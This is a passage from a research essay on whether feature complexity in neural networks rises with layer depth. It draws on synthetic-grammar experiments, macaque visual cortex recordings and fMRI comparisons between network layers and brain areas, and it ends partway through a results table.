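All of this is hard to correct for in a real language model, because nobody knows the correct descriptions. Researchers can instead generate data from rules they wrote themselves. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, did this with the random hierarchy model. In one version, a class label produces a pair of level-3 features, each of these produces a pair of level-2 features, and each of those produces a pair of input symbols, giving a string of eight symbols. Each label or feature can produce any of eight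 interchangeable pairs, called synonyms. The network has to predict the label from the string.

The test for where each level appears was to swap pairs for their synonyms and measure how much a layer's activations changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. A value near 0 means that the layer represents the feature and ignores which pair stands for it. In a convolutional network with four layers, swapping input pairs had almost no effect from layer 2 on, and swapping pairs of level-2 features had almost no effect from layer 3 on. The levels of the grammar therefore matched the layers of the network. All layers acquired this insensitivity at about the same amount of training data, roughly 4,000 of the nearly 17 million possible strings. The same architecture did not develop it with much less data, so it comes from learning.

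As synonyms merge, the intrinsic dimension of the activations falls, even though the features grow more complex.

Cagnetta and colleagues did not write descriptions of the network's features, but we can work them out. A level-2 feature is an alternation of eight two-symbol sequences. The table extends this to the higher levels.

| Feature | Components, using input symbols only | Grammatical depth, using input symbols only | Components, with names for the level below |
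|---|---|---|---|
| level 2 | 16 | 3 | 16 |
| level 3 | 256 | 5 | 16 |
| class label | 4,096 | 7 | 16 |

The count grows sixteenfold and grammatical depth grows by two at each level when the vocabulary contains only input symbols. Neither grows when the vocabulary has a name for every feature one level down. Both vocabularies give correct descriptions, but the first measures complexity relative to the input, while the second measures what one layer adds to the layer before.

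Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, draw a similar distinction using a simplified theory of training. In their theory, each layer picks out features that predict the label and are simple in terms of the previous layer's output, even if they are complicated in terms of the input. For example, the product of four numbers is a fourth-degree expression, but if one layer has already computed the products of two pairs, the next only has to multiply two numbers. The description length of features relative to the input could then rise with depth even if every layer did equally simple work.

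### Transformers trained on grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers of GPT-2 Small's size on artificial languages with seven levels. A root symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of those expands again, and so on down to strings of up to 729 tokens. The transformers received only the tokens as input. The researchers then used linear probes on the last layer to predict which higher symbol each token belongs to. For the hardest language, with three symbols at each level below the root, the accuracies were as follows:

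| Levels above the tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 100% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Untrained network | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

The untrained network does surprisingly well near the top of the grammar, perhaps because a token's position narrows down which large phrase it belongs to. Without this baseline, we would overestimate how much training contributes at the highest levels. Allen-Zhu and Li probed each layer and found that symbols higher in the grammar became readable only in later layers.

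In a variant of the task, each symbol at the bottom of the grammar stands for a set of interchangeable tokens, like a word class. The model encoded these sets in its token embeddings, before the first layer, so a trained model can detect a list of tokens without using any layers.

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, shows that the number of levels of rules a model uses doesn't always keep rising with depth until the last layer. The models predicted the last token of sentences from languages with three levels of rules. When every sentence had the same tree shape, a three-layer transformer did use one more level at each layer. The best prediction possible with one level was readable after layer 1, with two levels after layer 2, and with three after layer 3.

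When the tree shape varied, the same three tokens could be one phrase or parts of two, so the network had to build up possible phrases and use the rest of the sentence to rule out wrong ones. In both the 6-layer and 12-layer transformers, the most abstract symbol became readable around the middle of the network. The second half used it to refine the prediction of the last token.

This lets us distinguish between two explanations of the component count. If the count measures level in the grammar, it should stop rising for newly added features around the middle of such a network. If it keeps rising, it must reflect something else, such as the many situations that lead to the same prediction. Neither Allen-Zhu and Li nor Parley measured description length.

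### Programs compiled into transformers

A researcher can also write the computation directly into the weights. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns readable code into a working transformer, partly to provide test cases for interpretability tools. A program might mark every "x" in a text and then compute the share of tokens so far that are "x". Attention computes the share by averaging the marks, so the share must appear later in the network than the marks.

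In a network with known features, we can separate the length of a program from the number of steps it must run in sequence. Ten independent checks on the current token and ten operations that each need the previous result make programs of similar length, but the checks can all run in one layer, while the operations may need many. If component count follows the number of operations and not the longest chain, it predicts a feature's layer poorly even when every description is correct. No one appears to have published a test of this.

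Compiled models are much less efficient and realistic than trained ones, and according to *Tracr*, anyone is unlikely to compile a full language model. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs an intermediate kind of model, a transformer with hand-set attention heads that parses grammars of limited depth from the bottom up. Researchers could compare these transformers with networks that learned the same grammars from examples.

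### A controlled experiment

Together, these studies provide nearly everything needed to test description length against known answers:

1. Write a grammar with several levels, and two description languages for it. One has only the tokens, and the other also has a name for every higher symbol.
2. Train transformers with 6 and 12 layers on strings from the grammar. Keep untrained copies, and train others on the same strings with their tokens shuffled, which preserves token frequencies but destroys the grammar.
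3. Train several SAEs at each layer, once with equal sparsity across layers and once with equal reconstruction error.
4. Search for the most accurate description of each feature at every length, and separately ask an explainer for a single description.
5. Use probes to find the layer at which each level of the grammar becomes readable, and compare this with component count, grammatical depth and token entropy.

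If component count relative to the tokens is a good measure, it should rise with depth until the probes can read the highest symbols, and stay flat in the untrained networks and those trained on shuffled strings. A rise in the untrained networks would suggest that the architecture or the tools were causing it. If the count rose only in the explainer's descriptions and not in those found by the search, the explainer would be the cause. Replacing each token with a set of ordinary words, as in the variant by Allen-Zhu and Li, would also be worth trying, because the explainer can't use its knowledge of English on made-up symbols.

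A smaller experiment could use GPT-2. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares detection scores for SAEs trained on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy, using the same SAE design and settings for both. Researchers could train such SAEs at all 12 layers of the random copy and write semantic regexes for 1,000 features from each layer. At the price Boggust and colleagues paid, the descriptions would cost about $2.40.

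## Complexity along the visual cortex measured in single neurons

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem long before anyone labelled features in language models. They record from individual neurons, mostly in macaque monkeys, find which images activate each one, and compare the results between successive stages of the visual system. They have tested for decades whether complexity rises from stage to stage, and the confounds they found have close counterparts in artificial neural networks.

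### Areas and receptive fields

Signals from the eyes enter the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex. The ventral pathway, which is used to recognise objects, continues through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). IT has a posterior part, TEO, and an anterior part, TE. Some connections skip a stage, such as those from V2 to TEO, but Tanaka (1996), in *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, notes that more of them go step by step.

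According to Pasupathy et al. (2018), neurons in V1 signal the orientation and scale of whatever is at one position in the image. Some neurons in V2 respond to junctions between lines, and many in V4 respond to the curvature of an object's boundary. Neurons in IT respond to larger shapes, and some respond to faces.

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect it. Researchers measure its width in degrees of visual angle, and a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree. Chen and Naya (2021), in *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information*, give typical widths of 0.5 to 2 degrees in V1 (near the centre of gaze), 2 to 10 in V4 and 10 to 30 in IT. *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification* gives only 5.8 to 12 degrees for IT, but in all estimates receptive fields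 widen along the pathway.

### Simplifying an object until the response drops

To find out what a neuron responds to, Tanaka's group used a reduction method:

1. They isolate the activity of a single cell in an anaesthetised monkey.
2. They show the monkey many three-dimensional models of animals and plants, from different sides, and note which ones activate the cell.
3. They film these models and show the images on a screen to find the most effective one.
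4. They simplify that image step by step while monitoring the cell.
5. The simplest image that still produces the maximum response is the cell's critical feature.

For one cell, the experimenters reduced a water bottle to an upright ellipse with a projection pointing down from it. This critical feature is in effect a shortest adequate description in pictures, where adequate means that it still evokes the cell's maximum response. An advantage over the explainer for semantic regexes is that the experimenter tests every shorter version on the cell itself. But the method only removes detail from one starting object, so it gives an upper bound on the complexity of the cell's simplest effective stimulus.

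After the reduction, the group changed the critical feature in small ways to check that every part mattered. One TE cell responded best to a model of a pear, which they reduced to a rounded body with a smooth, concave neck and a rounded head pointing to ten o'clock. The cell did not respond to the body alone, the head alone, or the whole shape with a square head. Cutting the body in half lowered the response by 51%, giving the neck sharp corners lowered it by 78%, and straightening the neck lowered it by 85%. The length and width of the head made little difference. Random excerpts rarely test a semantic regex against near misses like these.

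The reduction sometimes fails. Tanaka describes five cells, recorded close together, that responded to faces. One needed only the eyes and nose, but the group found nothing simpler than a face for the other four. Those cells may need the whole face, or the experimenters may never have tried the right simplification.

Kobatake and Tanaka (1994), in *Neuronal selectivities to complex object features in the ventral visual pathway*, used the method to compare V2, V4, TEO and TE. They found each cell's critical feature, then showed the cell 32 simple stimuli (16 bars and 16 coloured squares). They divided its best response to a simple stimulus by its best response overall. A phrase as short as "a white horizontal bar" adequately describes what a cell with a ratio close to 1 responds to, but no phrase of that kind works for a cell with a ratio close to 0. They sorted the cells into three groups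 by this ratio, using cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75, which Tanaka calls arbitrary.

V2 cells showed no clear evidence of selectivity for complex features. In V4 and TEO, some cells responded maximally to a bar or square, some responded moderately and some showed almost no response. Most TE cells hardly responded to these simple stimuli. Tanaka argues that we should expect the mixture in V4 and TEO if those areas build complex selectivity from simple inputs. A random sample from such a circuit would include cells near its input, near its output and in between.

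Complexity does not rise evenly to the end of the pathway, since many cells in V4 and TEO already require features about as complex as those in TE. According to Tanaka, TE's contribution is to group cells with similar preferences into columns and make their responses independent of position. A TE cell responds to its preferred shape almost anywhere in a large receptive field, while a TEO cell with a similar preference responds only when the shape is in a particular place. Much of the complexity measured in TE may therefore come from V4 and TEO, just as an SAE at layer 10 can find features that layer 3 computed.

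### The choice of stimuli

Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, describe a circular problem. To learn what an area encodes, researchers have to show it the best stimulus, but they can't know which stimulus is best until they have shown it. The standard account of V1 comes largely from experiments with bars and gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), while studies of IT often start from objects, and researchers who show early areas only simple stimuli will find only simple preferences there.

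One remedy is to show every area the same pictures. Hegdé and Van Essen (2007), in *A comparative study of shape representation in macaque visual areas*, recorded from V2 and V4 in awake monkeys, using both simple stimuli (bars and ordinary gratings) and more complex ones (angles, intersections, arcs, and gratings with curved or radiating stripes). They scaled every stimulus to the cell's receptive field.

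V2 and V4 overlapped a great deal in their responses to shape. Some shape characteristics, including simple ones, changed V4 responses more, while many others, including complex ones, changed V2 responses more. Some V1 cells were also selective for complex shapes, and V1 as a whole differed only modestly from V2. The areas showed clear differences, but these did not follow the anatomical order.

This is strong evidence against a steady rise from V1 to V4, at least for shapes of this kind. We can't infer much about IT from it, because the researchers did not record there and used stimuli of at most intermediate complexity. A V4 cell that prefers something more elaborate than an arc would also look less selective than it is.

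End-stopping could also explain the evidence for complex selectivity in V1. Many V1 cells are end-stopped, meaning they respond less to a bar once it extends beyond a certain length. Such a cell may respond to a curve only because the part with the right orientation is short. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, argue that the 2007 study had too few control stimuli to rule this out.

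They used far more stimuli, making 9,500 by rotating and shifting 138 basic patterns. Of these, 1,600 were edges, bars and gratings, and 7,900 were corners, curves, crosses and combinations. They recorded from the upper layers of V1 in two awake monkeys using two-photon imaging, in which a protein makes active cells glow under a microscope. One monkey saw the full set and the other saw about half. They analysed nearly 1,600 cells.

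They counted a cell as selective for complex patterns only if no edge, bar or grating produced more than half of its maximum response. In one monkey 44% of the cells met this standard, and in the other 51% did. Cells that preferred curves responded on average 4.3 and 4.7 times as strongly to their best curve as to their best simple stimulus. A cell with a ratio of 4.3 would score 0.23 on Kobatake and Tanaka's scale, which would put it in the same group as most cells in TE. This comparison is rough because the two studies measured activity differently.

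Tang and colleagues also applied a version of the reduction method to four cells. One cell preferred a sharp corner at a particular angle. Its response fell when they turned either side of the corner or deleted the tip, the base or the shoulders. Another cell preferred the smooth edge of a black disc. Replacing the curve with a straight edge greatly reduced the response, and bending that edge into an angle restored some of it. Adding a tiny bump to the curve almost abolished the response.

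More than 70% of the cells that preferred complex patterns were also tuned to orientation, so an experiment that used only bars would have classified them as ordinary orientation cells, and a description such as "a bar at 45 degrees" would have fit all the results. Other highly selective cells barely respond unless their preferred pattern appears, so an experimenter with a few hundred stimuli could miss them.

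One objection to these results is that the artificial patterns may have biased them. *A Large Dataset of Macaque V1 Responses to Natural Images* (2023) therefore used recordings of 1,689 V1 neurons from monkeys viewing 30,000 to 50,000 natural images, and it also reports complexity in V1's code. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that many V1 cells with no orientation preference respond strongly to plaids, which are two gratings laid over each other. A corner or a plaid is still much simpler than a face, so even if these findings are all right, complexity could rise from V1 to IT, though from a higher starting point than the standard account assumes.

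The choice of recording site can also change the result. In V4, Gallant, Braun and Van Essen (1993), in *Selectivity for polar, hyperbolic, and Cartesian gratings in macaque visual cortex*, found that 16% of 118 cells preferred gratings with curved or radiating stripes and 8% preferred straight ones. Jiang, Andolina and colleagues (2021), in *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*, first scanned V4 for patches that respond to curves and corners, then recorded from those patches. In a similar comparison, they found 48.4% and 2.2%. In the same patches, 64.7% of cells preferred curves and corners to bars, and 1.5% preferred bars. Complexity seems to rise when these figures are compared with the V1 results, but part of the difference comes from where Jiang and colleagues chose to record.

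The description length of a cell's preferred feature also depends on the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues tested whether cells that prefer curves respond to a combination of several orientations, which would make a curve more complex than a bar. They used shapes made of three straight segments that closely resembled curves. Cells with a strong preference for smooth curves did not respond strongly to these shapes, so they seem to detect smoothness. A description language that includes "smooth curve" can describe such a cell with one component, while a language with only straight lines needs several and still describes it incorrectly.

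A language model's stimuli are the text that researchers run through it. If that text doesn't include a feature's strongest trigger, the feature's description will cover only weaker triggers.

### The size of the receptive field

Receptive fields grow along the pathway, and Chen and Naya note that the reported complexity of responses grows with them. A receptive field 5 degrees wide covers 25 times as much of the image as one that is 1 degree wide, so it can contain many more edges and corners. Suppose every neuron combines the outputs of four neighbouring neurons from the previous area, in the same way in every area. A neuron in the second area then depends on 4 parts of the image, one in the third on 16 and one in the fourth on 64. A description that lists the parts grows fourfold at each step, although no area performs a new kind of computation.

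Hegdé and Van Essen suggest that the areas have so much in common because the cortex may use copies of the same circuits in several areas, each working at a larger spatial scale than the last. They matched the size of the stimuli to the receptive fields, which removed most of the difference in scale, and the remaining differences between areas did not follow the hierarchy.

Size also mattered in *Neural sensitivity to radial frequency patterns in the visual cortex* (2025), which used circles with wavy outlines that varied in the number and height of their waves. Responses depended on both the visual area and the size of the receptive field relative to the stimulus. V1 responded broadly to all the patterns, while some sites in V4 responded to only a few. Fewer sites in posterior IT than in V4 were this selective.

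But receptive field size can't fully explain the rise in complexity. Receptive fields grow a great deal from TEO to TE, yet Tanaka finds that cells in both areas can have similar critical features. The larger fields let TE cells detect the same shape in more places, which adds no parts to its description.

Whether receptive field size is a confound depends on the claim. Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, point out that neuroscientists use the word "hierarchy" in several senses, mainly for a progression of scales in which small features serve as parts of larger ones. Researchers who mean only this can count the growth of receptive fields as part of the hierarchy, but those who claim that later areas do harder computations have to remove its effect first.

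The counterpart in a language model is the amount of earlier text that can affect a feature. This amount can grow with depth because each layer combines information that previous layers have gathered.

### Images evolved to drive neurons

*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) comes closest to measuring description length in the brain. Rose, Johnson and colleagues implanted electrodes at 128 sites in two monkeys, spread across the border of V1 and V2, V4, and posterior and central IT. At most sites, the electrodes recorded several neurons at once.

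They first tested the sites with 754 photographs and artificial images, including Gabor patches, which are small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges. In the two monkeys, responses varied with the orientation of a Gabor patch at 75% and 81% of sites in V1/V2, 31% and 69% in V4, and 6% and 22% in IT. This decline from V1/V2 to IT agrees with the standard account. Yet sites in every area, including V1/V2, responded more strongly to the best photograph than to the best artificial image.

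Next, the researchers used each site's responses to create an image that would activate it strongly. A generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, produced 30 images from random lists. The researchers showed these to the monkey and recorded how strongly the site responded to each. A search algorithm then proposed new lists that were likely to produce stronger responses, and the cycle repeated. They ran 252 of these experiments and called the final images prototypes.

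The prototypes differed between areas as the standard account predicts. Those from V1/V2 often contained black and white contours, and those from IT often resembled faces, bodies or fruit. To check this impression, the researchers ran the prototypes through AlexNet, an image classifier. AlexNet units that detect black and white stripes responded most to the V1/V2 prototypes, and units tuned to curved stripes responded most to those from V4.

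The search also took longer in later areas. The table gives the median number of generations needed to reach half of the maximum response.

| Area | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| V4 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| IT | 17.5 | 16.4 |

Rose and colleagues interpret this as an increase in specificity, meaning that fewer images strongly activate a neuron in IT. When they evolved images for AlexNet units, the search also took more generations at each successive layer. Weaker responses could also slow the search, and in monkey A the gain in firing rate was less than half as large in IT as in V1/V2. But in monkey B the gains were nearly equal, and the search was still slower in IT.

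A search can be slow because the target has a long description, but also because the algorithm starts far from the target or has to change many settings together. The researchers therefore measured the complexity of the prototypes directly, with a method based on the MDL principle. They broke each image down into wave patterns of different frequencies and counted how many they needed to rebuild it. The complexity ratio is that number divided by the total number of wave patterns. If an image consists of 10,000 wave patterns and 1,600 of them are enough to rebuild it, its ratio is 0.16.

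| Images | Median complexity ratio |
|---|---|
| Gabor patches | 0.001 |
| gratings and line shapes | 0.010 |
| shapes with curved outlines | 0.033 |
| first generation of synthetic images | 0.033 |
| **prototypes from neurons** | **0.161 and 0.162** |
| images evolved towards a random target | 0.196 and 0.204 |
| prototypes from AlexNet units | 0.209 |
| images from shuffled prototype lists | 0.224 and 0.226 |
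| photographs | 0.489 |

Paired values are for the two monkeys. The neurons' prototypes were far more complex than the stimuli of classic experiments and far simpler than photographs. They were also simpler than the images the generator tended to produce without guidance from neurons, so the search did not just add detail until it reached the generator's limit. Counting the distinct segments in each image gave a similar result, with about 50 for prototypes, 60 for shuffled prototypes and 13 to 20 for classic stimuli.

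The compression-based complexity ratio did not differ systematically between areas (P = 0.07 in one monkey and 0.90 in the other). By this measure, complexity did not clearly rise from earlier to later areas, even though what the images depicted changed as expected and the search took longer in later areas.

Rose and colleagues did not find this surprising, because they had not matched the size of the images to the receptive fields. Most images were 2 or 3 degrees wide, larger than the usual receptive field near the centre of gaze in V1, V2 or V4. A V1 neuron may have determined only a small part of the image, while the generator filled in the rest. The ratio for V1/V2 would then include a lot of detail that the neurons did not determine.

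They give one reason to think that this was only part of the explanation. Some AlexNet units have a receptive field of 11 by 11 pixels in a 227 by 227 image, or about 0.2% of its area. Images evolved for these units had higher ratios than those from the monkeys. This suggests that the V1/V2 sites influenced more of the image than such units do, perhaps through the area surrounding the receptive field. Even so, the ratios are upper limits. Scaling each image to the receptive field, or measuring only the part inside it, could give a fairer comparison.

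The researchers' other explanation is that each signal came from several neurons. If three neighbouring V1 cells prefer edges at slightly different positions and angles, the prototype will contain all three edges and look more complex than the edge any one cell prefers.

The prototypes may also have been less adequate in IT. The researchers had chosen reference images that the site responded to well. The prototypes produced stronger responses than these images in 97% and 89% of experiments in V1/V2, but in only 61% and 55% in IT. If the search stopped short of the best image more often in IT, the ratios don't compare equally good descriptions, and we can't tell whether better IT images would be more or less complex.

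Finally, the wave patterns are a description language that suits some images better than others. A large grating needs very few of them because it is nearly a wave pattern already. Tanaka's ellipse with a projection takes only a few words to describe, but its sharp outline needs many waves. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from what neuroscientists often mean by complexity, since it applies to the pattern of light in an image and not to the object it depicts. A black and white texture from V1 and a blurry face from IT can have the same ratio.

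The fixed image size corresponds to giving the explainer excerpts of the same length at every layer, and the mixed signals correspond to SAE features with several unrelated meanings.

### Cell types, timing and learning

Each visual area contains different types of neurons, so the average complexity measured there also depends on which ones an experiment samples. Su and El-Shamayleh (2026) used light to identify excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less active, in the visual cortex of macaques. Inhibitory neurons signalled simple shapes almost exclusively, while excitatory neurons signalled both simple and complex ones. Two experiments in the same area could therefore find different levels of complexity if they recorded different proportions of the two types. The average complexity of features found by an SAE has the same problem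 if the SAE recovers common features and misses rare ones.

Su and El-Shamayleh also found that excitatory neurons became selective for complex shapes gradually after a stimulus appeared. The complexity measured in a single area can therefore be low or high depending on when researchers measure it. The cortex has feedback and sideways connections, so a V4 neuron may take part in more steps of computation later in its response than would be expected from its position in the pathway. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, so its depth is a better guide to the number of steps, at least within a single pass.

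The fifth premise is harder to test in the cortex than in a network, because there is no adult monkey with randomly connected neurons to record from. Tanaka describes evidence that learning changes what late neurons prefer. Two adult monkeys spent a year learning to tell apart 28 moderately complex shapes. Afterwards, about 25% of their TE cells responded more strongly to one of these shapes than to any of the animal and plant models, compared with 5% in untrained monkeys. The experiment did not cover V4 or TEO, so it can't show whether learning makes complexity rise from area to area.

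Simulations suggest that more varied training images can lead late neurons to learn simpler features. Gardner and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Eguchi and others, that learned shapes whose sides could each take several forms. With four sides that are each either concave or convex, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible shapes but only 2 × 4 = 8 different sides. With more sides and forms, the number of shapes soon far exceeds the number of neurons, and the model's late neurons then learned individual sides instead of whole shapes.

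Khosla and Wehbe trained networks to predict brain scans of human regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies, words or places. When they removed every image of a region's preferred category from the training data, the networks mostly still preferred that category. They conclude that these regions respond to general visual patterns that are typical of the preferred category but also occur elsewhere. "Face" would then be a short and fairly accurate description of what activates a face-selective region, while an exact description of the underlying pattern could be much longer, or short only in a vocabulary we don't have.

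## Matching network layers to areas of the brain

Neuroscientists can rarely record from single neurons in people, so much of the evidence about the human visual cortex comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active, in small cubes of brain called voxels. Each voxel contains many thousands of neurons, so a scan can't show what any one of them responds to. To match voxels to the layers of an image network, researchers show the same pictures to a person and to the network, predict each voxel's activity from each layer, and see which layer predicts it best.

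### A gradient from V1 to later areas

Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used scans of one person who had viewed 1,870 greyscale photographs. Their network had eight layers and had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each voxel and each layer, they fitted a weighted sum:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

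Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activities of the layer's units. They fitted the weights on 1,750 photographs, assigned each voxel to the layer with the lowest error on photographs left out of the fit, and tested the predictions on the other 120. They kept the 13% of voxels they could predict better than chance. The last area in the table, the lateral occipital complex (LOC), responds to objects.

| Area | Average best layer | Correlation between predicted and real responses |
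|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC | 4.9 | 0.30 |

The layer that best predicts each area's responses gets deeper in the expected order, with the largest step between V4 and LOC. The predictions are much weaker in the later areas, where a correlation of 0.30 means they account for about 9% of the variance in the responses. Some of the remaining variance is noise in the scans.

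Other researchers have found the same order with different methods. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* tested whether pictures that evoke similar activity in a layer also evoke similar activity in a brain area. Early layers matched areas at the back of the brain and late layers matched areas further forward, in both the dorsal and ventral pathways. According to *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), the order is largely consistent between two large fMRI datasets.

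Later visual areas match later network layers on average, but individual sites often depart from this pattern. *Neural encoding with affine feature response transforms* (2025) reports that the best-matching layers shift later from V1 to V4 in macaques, but only about half of the signals in each area matched that area's most common layer. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026), the correlation between a region's distance from V1 and its best-matching layer was 0.35, so distance accounts for about 12% of the variation in best-matching layer.

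Even so, the match is now so widely accepted that Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used it in *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes* to demonstrate what their new scans of 30 people could show. The risk is that researchers who expect good data to show the gradient will treat a dataset without it as faulty, rather than as evidence against the gradient.

### What layer number stands for

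Güçlü and van Gerven conclude that later areas of the brain represent more complex features, but they measured complexity only in the network. For each unit, they produced a picture of what it detects by running the network backwards from the unit to the image. They compressed the picture and used the file size to estimate its Kolmogorov complexity. The average file size rose with layer number. In the version they published in 2015, it rose from each of the five convolutional layers to the next, which would have a probability of 1 in 120 if all orders were equally likely.

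Like the description lengths discussed earlier, compressed file size is only an upper bound and depends on the method. It can also grow with depth because later units respond to larger patches of the image, and larger pictures usually make larger files. The 2015 version used a normalised file size, which may remove some of this effect. When Rose and colleagues compressed images evolved for real neurons in monkeys, they found no systematic difference between areas.

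The argument about the brain is that later layers have more complex features and later areas resemble later layers, so later areas must have more complex features too. But the comparison between areas and layers measures only resemblance, so the conclusion depends on what changes from earlier to later layers. If later layers differ from earlier ones mainly in how much of the image they cover, the gradient may only show that later areas also cover more of the image.

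Citing the gradient in the cortex as independent evidence that complexity rises with depth in a network would be circular, because that rise is one of the assumptions used to infer the gradient.

Researchers still use layer number as a measure of feature complexity. Carricarte, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-specific spatiotemporal dynamics of feedforward and feedback in human visual object perception*, compared brain activity with four layers of a vision transformer. Early visual cortex matched layer 2 best and LOC matched layer 4 best, which they interpret as a rise from low-to-medium to medium-to-high complexity. They explicitly assume that feature complexity increases from layer to layer, and therefore that the best-matching layer indicates the complexity of the brain's features. They also claim that complexity increases at later times, but the journal's assessment mentions concerns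 about the modelling choices behind this claim. *Representational Content of Oscillatory Brain Activity during Object Recognition* warns against calling a brain signal simple because it resembles activity in V1, but then uses network layers to measure complexity, which raises the same question of whether resembling a layer shows how complex a signal is.

In several cases, layer number and complexity clearly come apart:

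- *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) matched SAE features from several image networks to brain areas. Most followed the usual order, but the final layer of SAM, a network that outlines objects, matched early visual cortex. The researchers suggest that outlining depends more on low-level features.
- Orientation is about the simplest feature in vision, yet *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* found it in macaque IT. The voxels there that responded to orientation were not selective for complex objects, and the same was true of orientation units in the top layers of image networks.
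- In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), the best-matching layer of vision models rose from the back of the cortex to the front while people looked at scenes. Language models matched some of the same regions but showed no such gradient. The researchers think the match may depend on a loose collection of concepts and not on syntax built up step by step.

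The complexity of a feature also differs from the complexity of the picture that activates it. *Representations of naturalistic stimulus complexity* reports that activity throughout the visual cortex varied with the complexity of photographs, but this sensitivity decreased from lower to higher areas. An area can respond strongly to a complex photograph because its neurons detect many simple edges in it.

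### Networks with random weights

If the gradient comes from learning, it should disappear in untrained networks. In their 2015 version, Güçlü and van Gerven tested nine networks with random weights. These predicted brain activity less accurately in every area and did not show the gradient. *Brain hierarchy score* instead used brain activity to predict the units of 29 networks, both trained and untrained, and checked whether later layers matched later areas. The untrained versions generally scored lower, and activity in higher visual areas predicted the units in their higher layers less well.

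Training therefore contributes to the match. But architecture alone can produce a trend with depth, as *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* shows. It compared an untrained image network with rats that had to recognise objects after changes in position, size and rotation. Successive layers came closer to the rats' pattern of accuracy.

Random networks also show a problem with matching a brain area to its best layer. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) measured how closely the similarities between pictures in each layer matched those in each brain area. In an untrained network, a late layer matched V1 best, with a correlation of 0.102, compared with 0.053 for the first layer. The trained network matched V1 best at its first layer, but with a correlation of only 0.022. The late layer reduces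 its input to 512 numbers, and the researchers think the result happens to resemble the fMRI signal. They caution that the best layer can be misleading when layers differ in size. Layer sizes also differ in the network that Güçlü and van Gerven used, where layer 1 has 131,424 units and layer 8 has 1,000.

### Three kinds of hierarchy

Even a reliable gradient could have more than one meaning. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, distinguish three kinds of hierarchy:

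- In a compositional hierarchy, later representations take more nonlinear steps to compute than earlier ones.
- In an entailment hierarchy, later representations need the earlier ones as preliminary stages. A good model of V4 would then have to include a good model of V1.
- In an integration hierarchy, later representations combine information from a wider part of the image.

One kind of hierarchy can exist without the others. Suppose two units each process the image in a single step, but one covers a small patch and the other covers a large one. These units form an integration hierarchy. Both take one step, so they do not form a compositional hierarchy, and neither uses the other's output, so they do not form an entailment hierarchy.

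To find out which kinds are necessary for predicting brain activity, St-Yves and colleagues used fMRI scans of eight people. Each person viewed 9,000 to 10,000 natural scenes, usually three times each, for a total of 213,000 trials across all eight. The analysis covered nearly 30,000 voxels in V1, V2, V3 and V4.

They trained two networks to predict the scans directly. The single-branch network has one stack of layers for all four areas, while the multi-branch network has a separate stack for each area, and each stack learned independently. The prediction for each voxel could use layers throughout its stack, so both networks could form any of the three hierarchies. For comparison, they also used AlexNet, which had never been trained on brain activity.

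The two brain-trained networks were almost equally accurate. In V1 to V3, each was better for about half of the voxels, while in V4 the multi-branch network was better for 68%. The multi-branch network has more adjustable weights, but neither design had a clear advantage when the networks had equal capacity.

#### How they tested for each kind

The measure of integration was the region of the image used to predict each voxel's response. This region widened from V1 to V4 in both networks.

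The test for composition measured the share of a network's explained variance that its upper half alone could not account for. For example, if the full network explains 40% of a voxel's variance and the upper half alone explains 16%, the lower half's unique share is 24/40, or 60%. In a compositional hierarchy, this share should fall from V1 to V4, because later areas should depend more on the upper layers.

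The test for entailment had three steps:

1. They put the representations for each area into a separate network. The multi-branch network already had this form. For AlexNet and the single-branch network, they trained new networks to copy the predictions for each area.
2. They froze the network for one area, such as V4, and fitted a new readout to predict another, such as V1.
3. They recorded how much accuracy this lost, and repeated the test for every pair of areas.

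In an entailment hierarchy, the V4 network should predict V1 well, but the V1 network should predict V4 badly. An index summarising the losses is 1 for strict entailment and 0 for no entailment.

| Test | AlexNet | Single-branch | Multi-branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive fields widen from V1 to V4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Unique share of lower layers, V1 | about 60% | about 60% | about 75% |
| Unique share of lower layers, V4 | about 30% | about 30% | over 90% |
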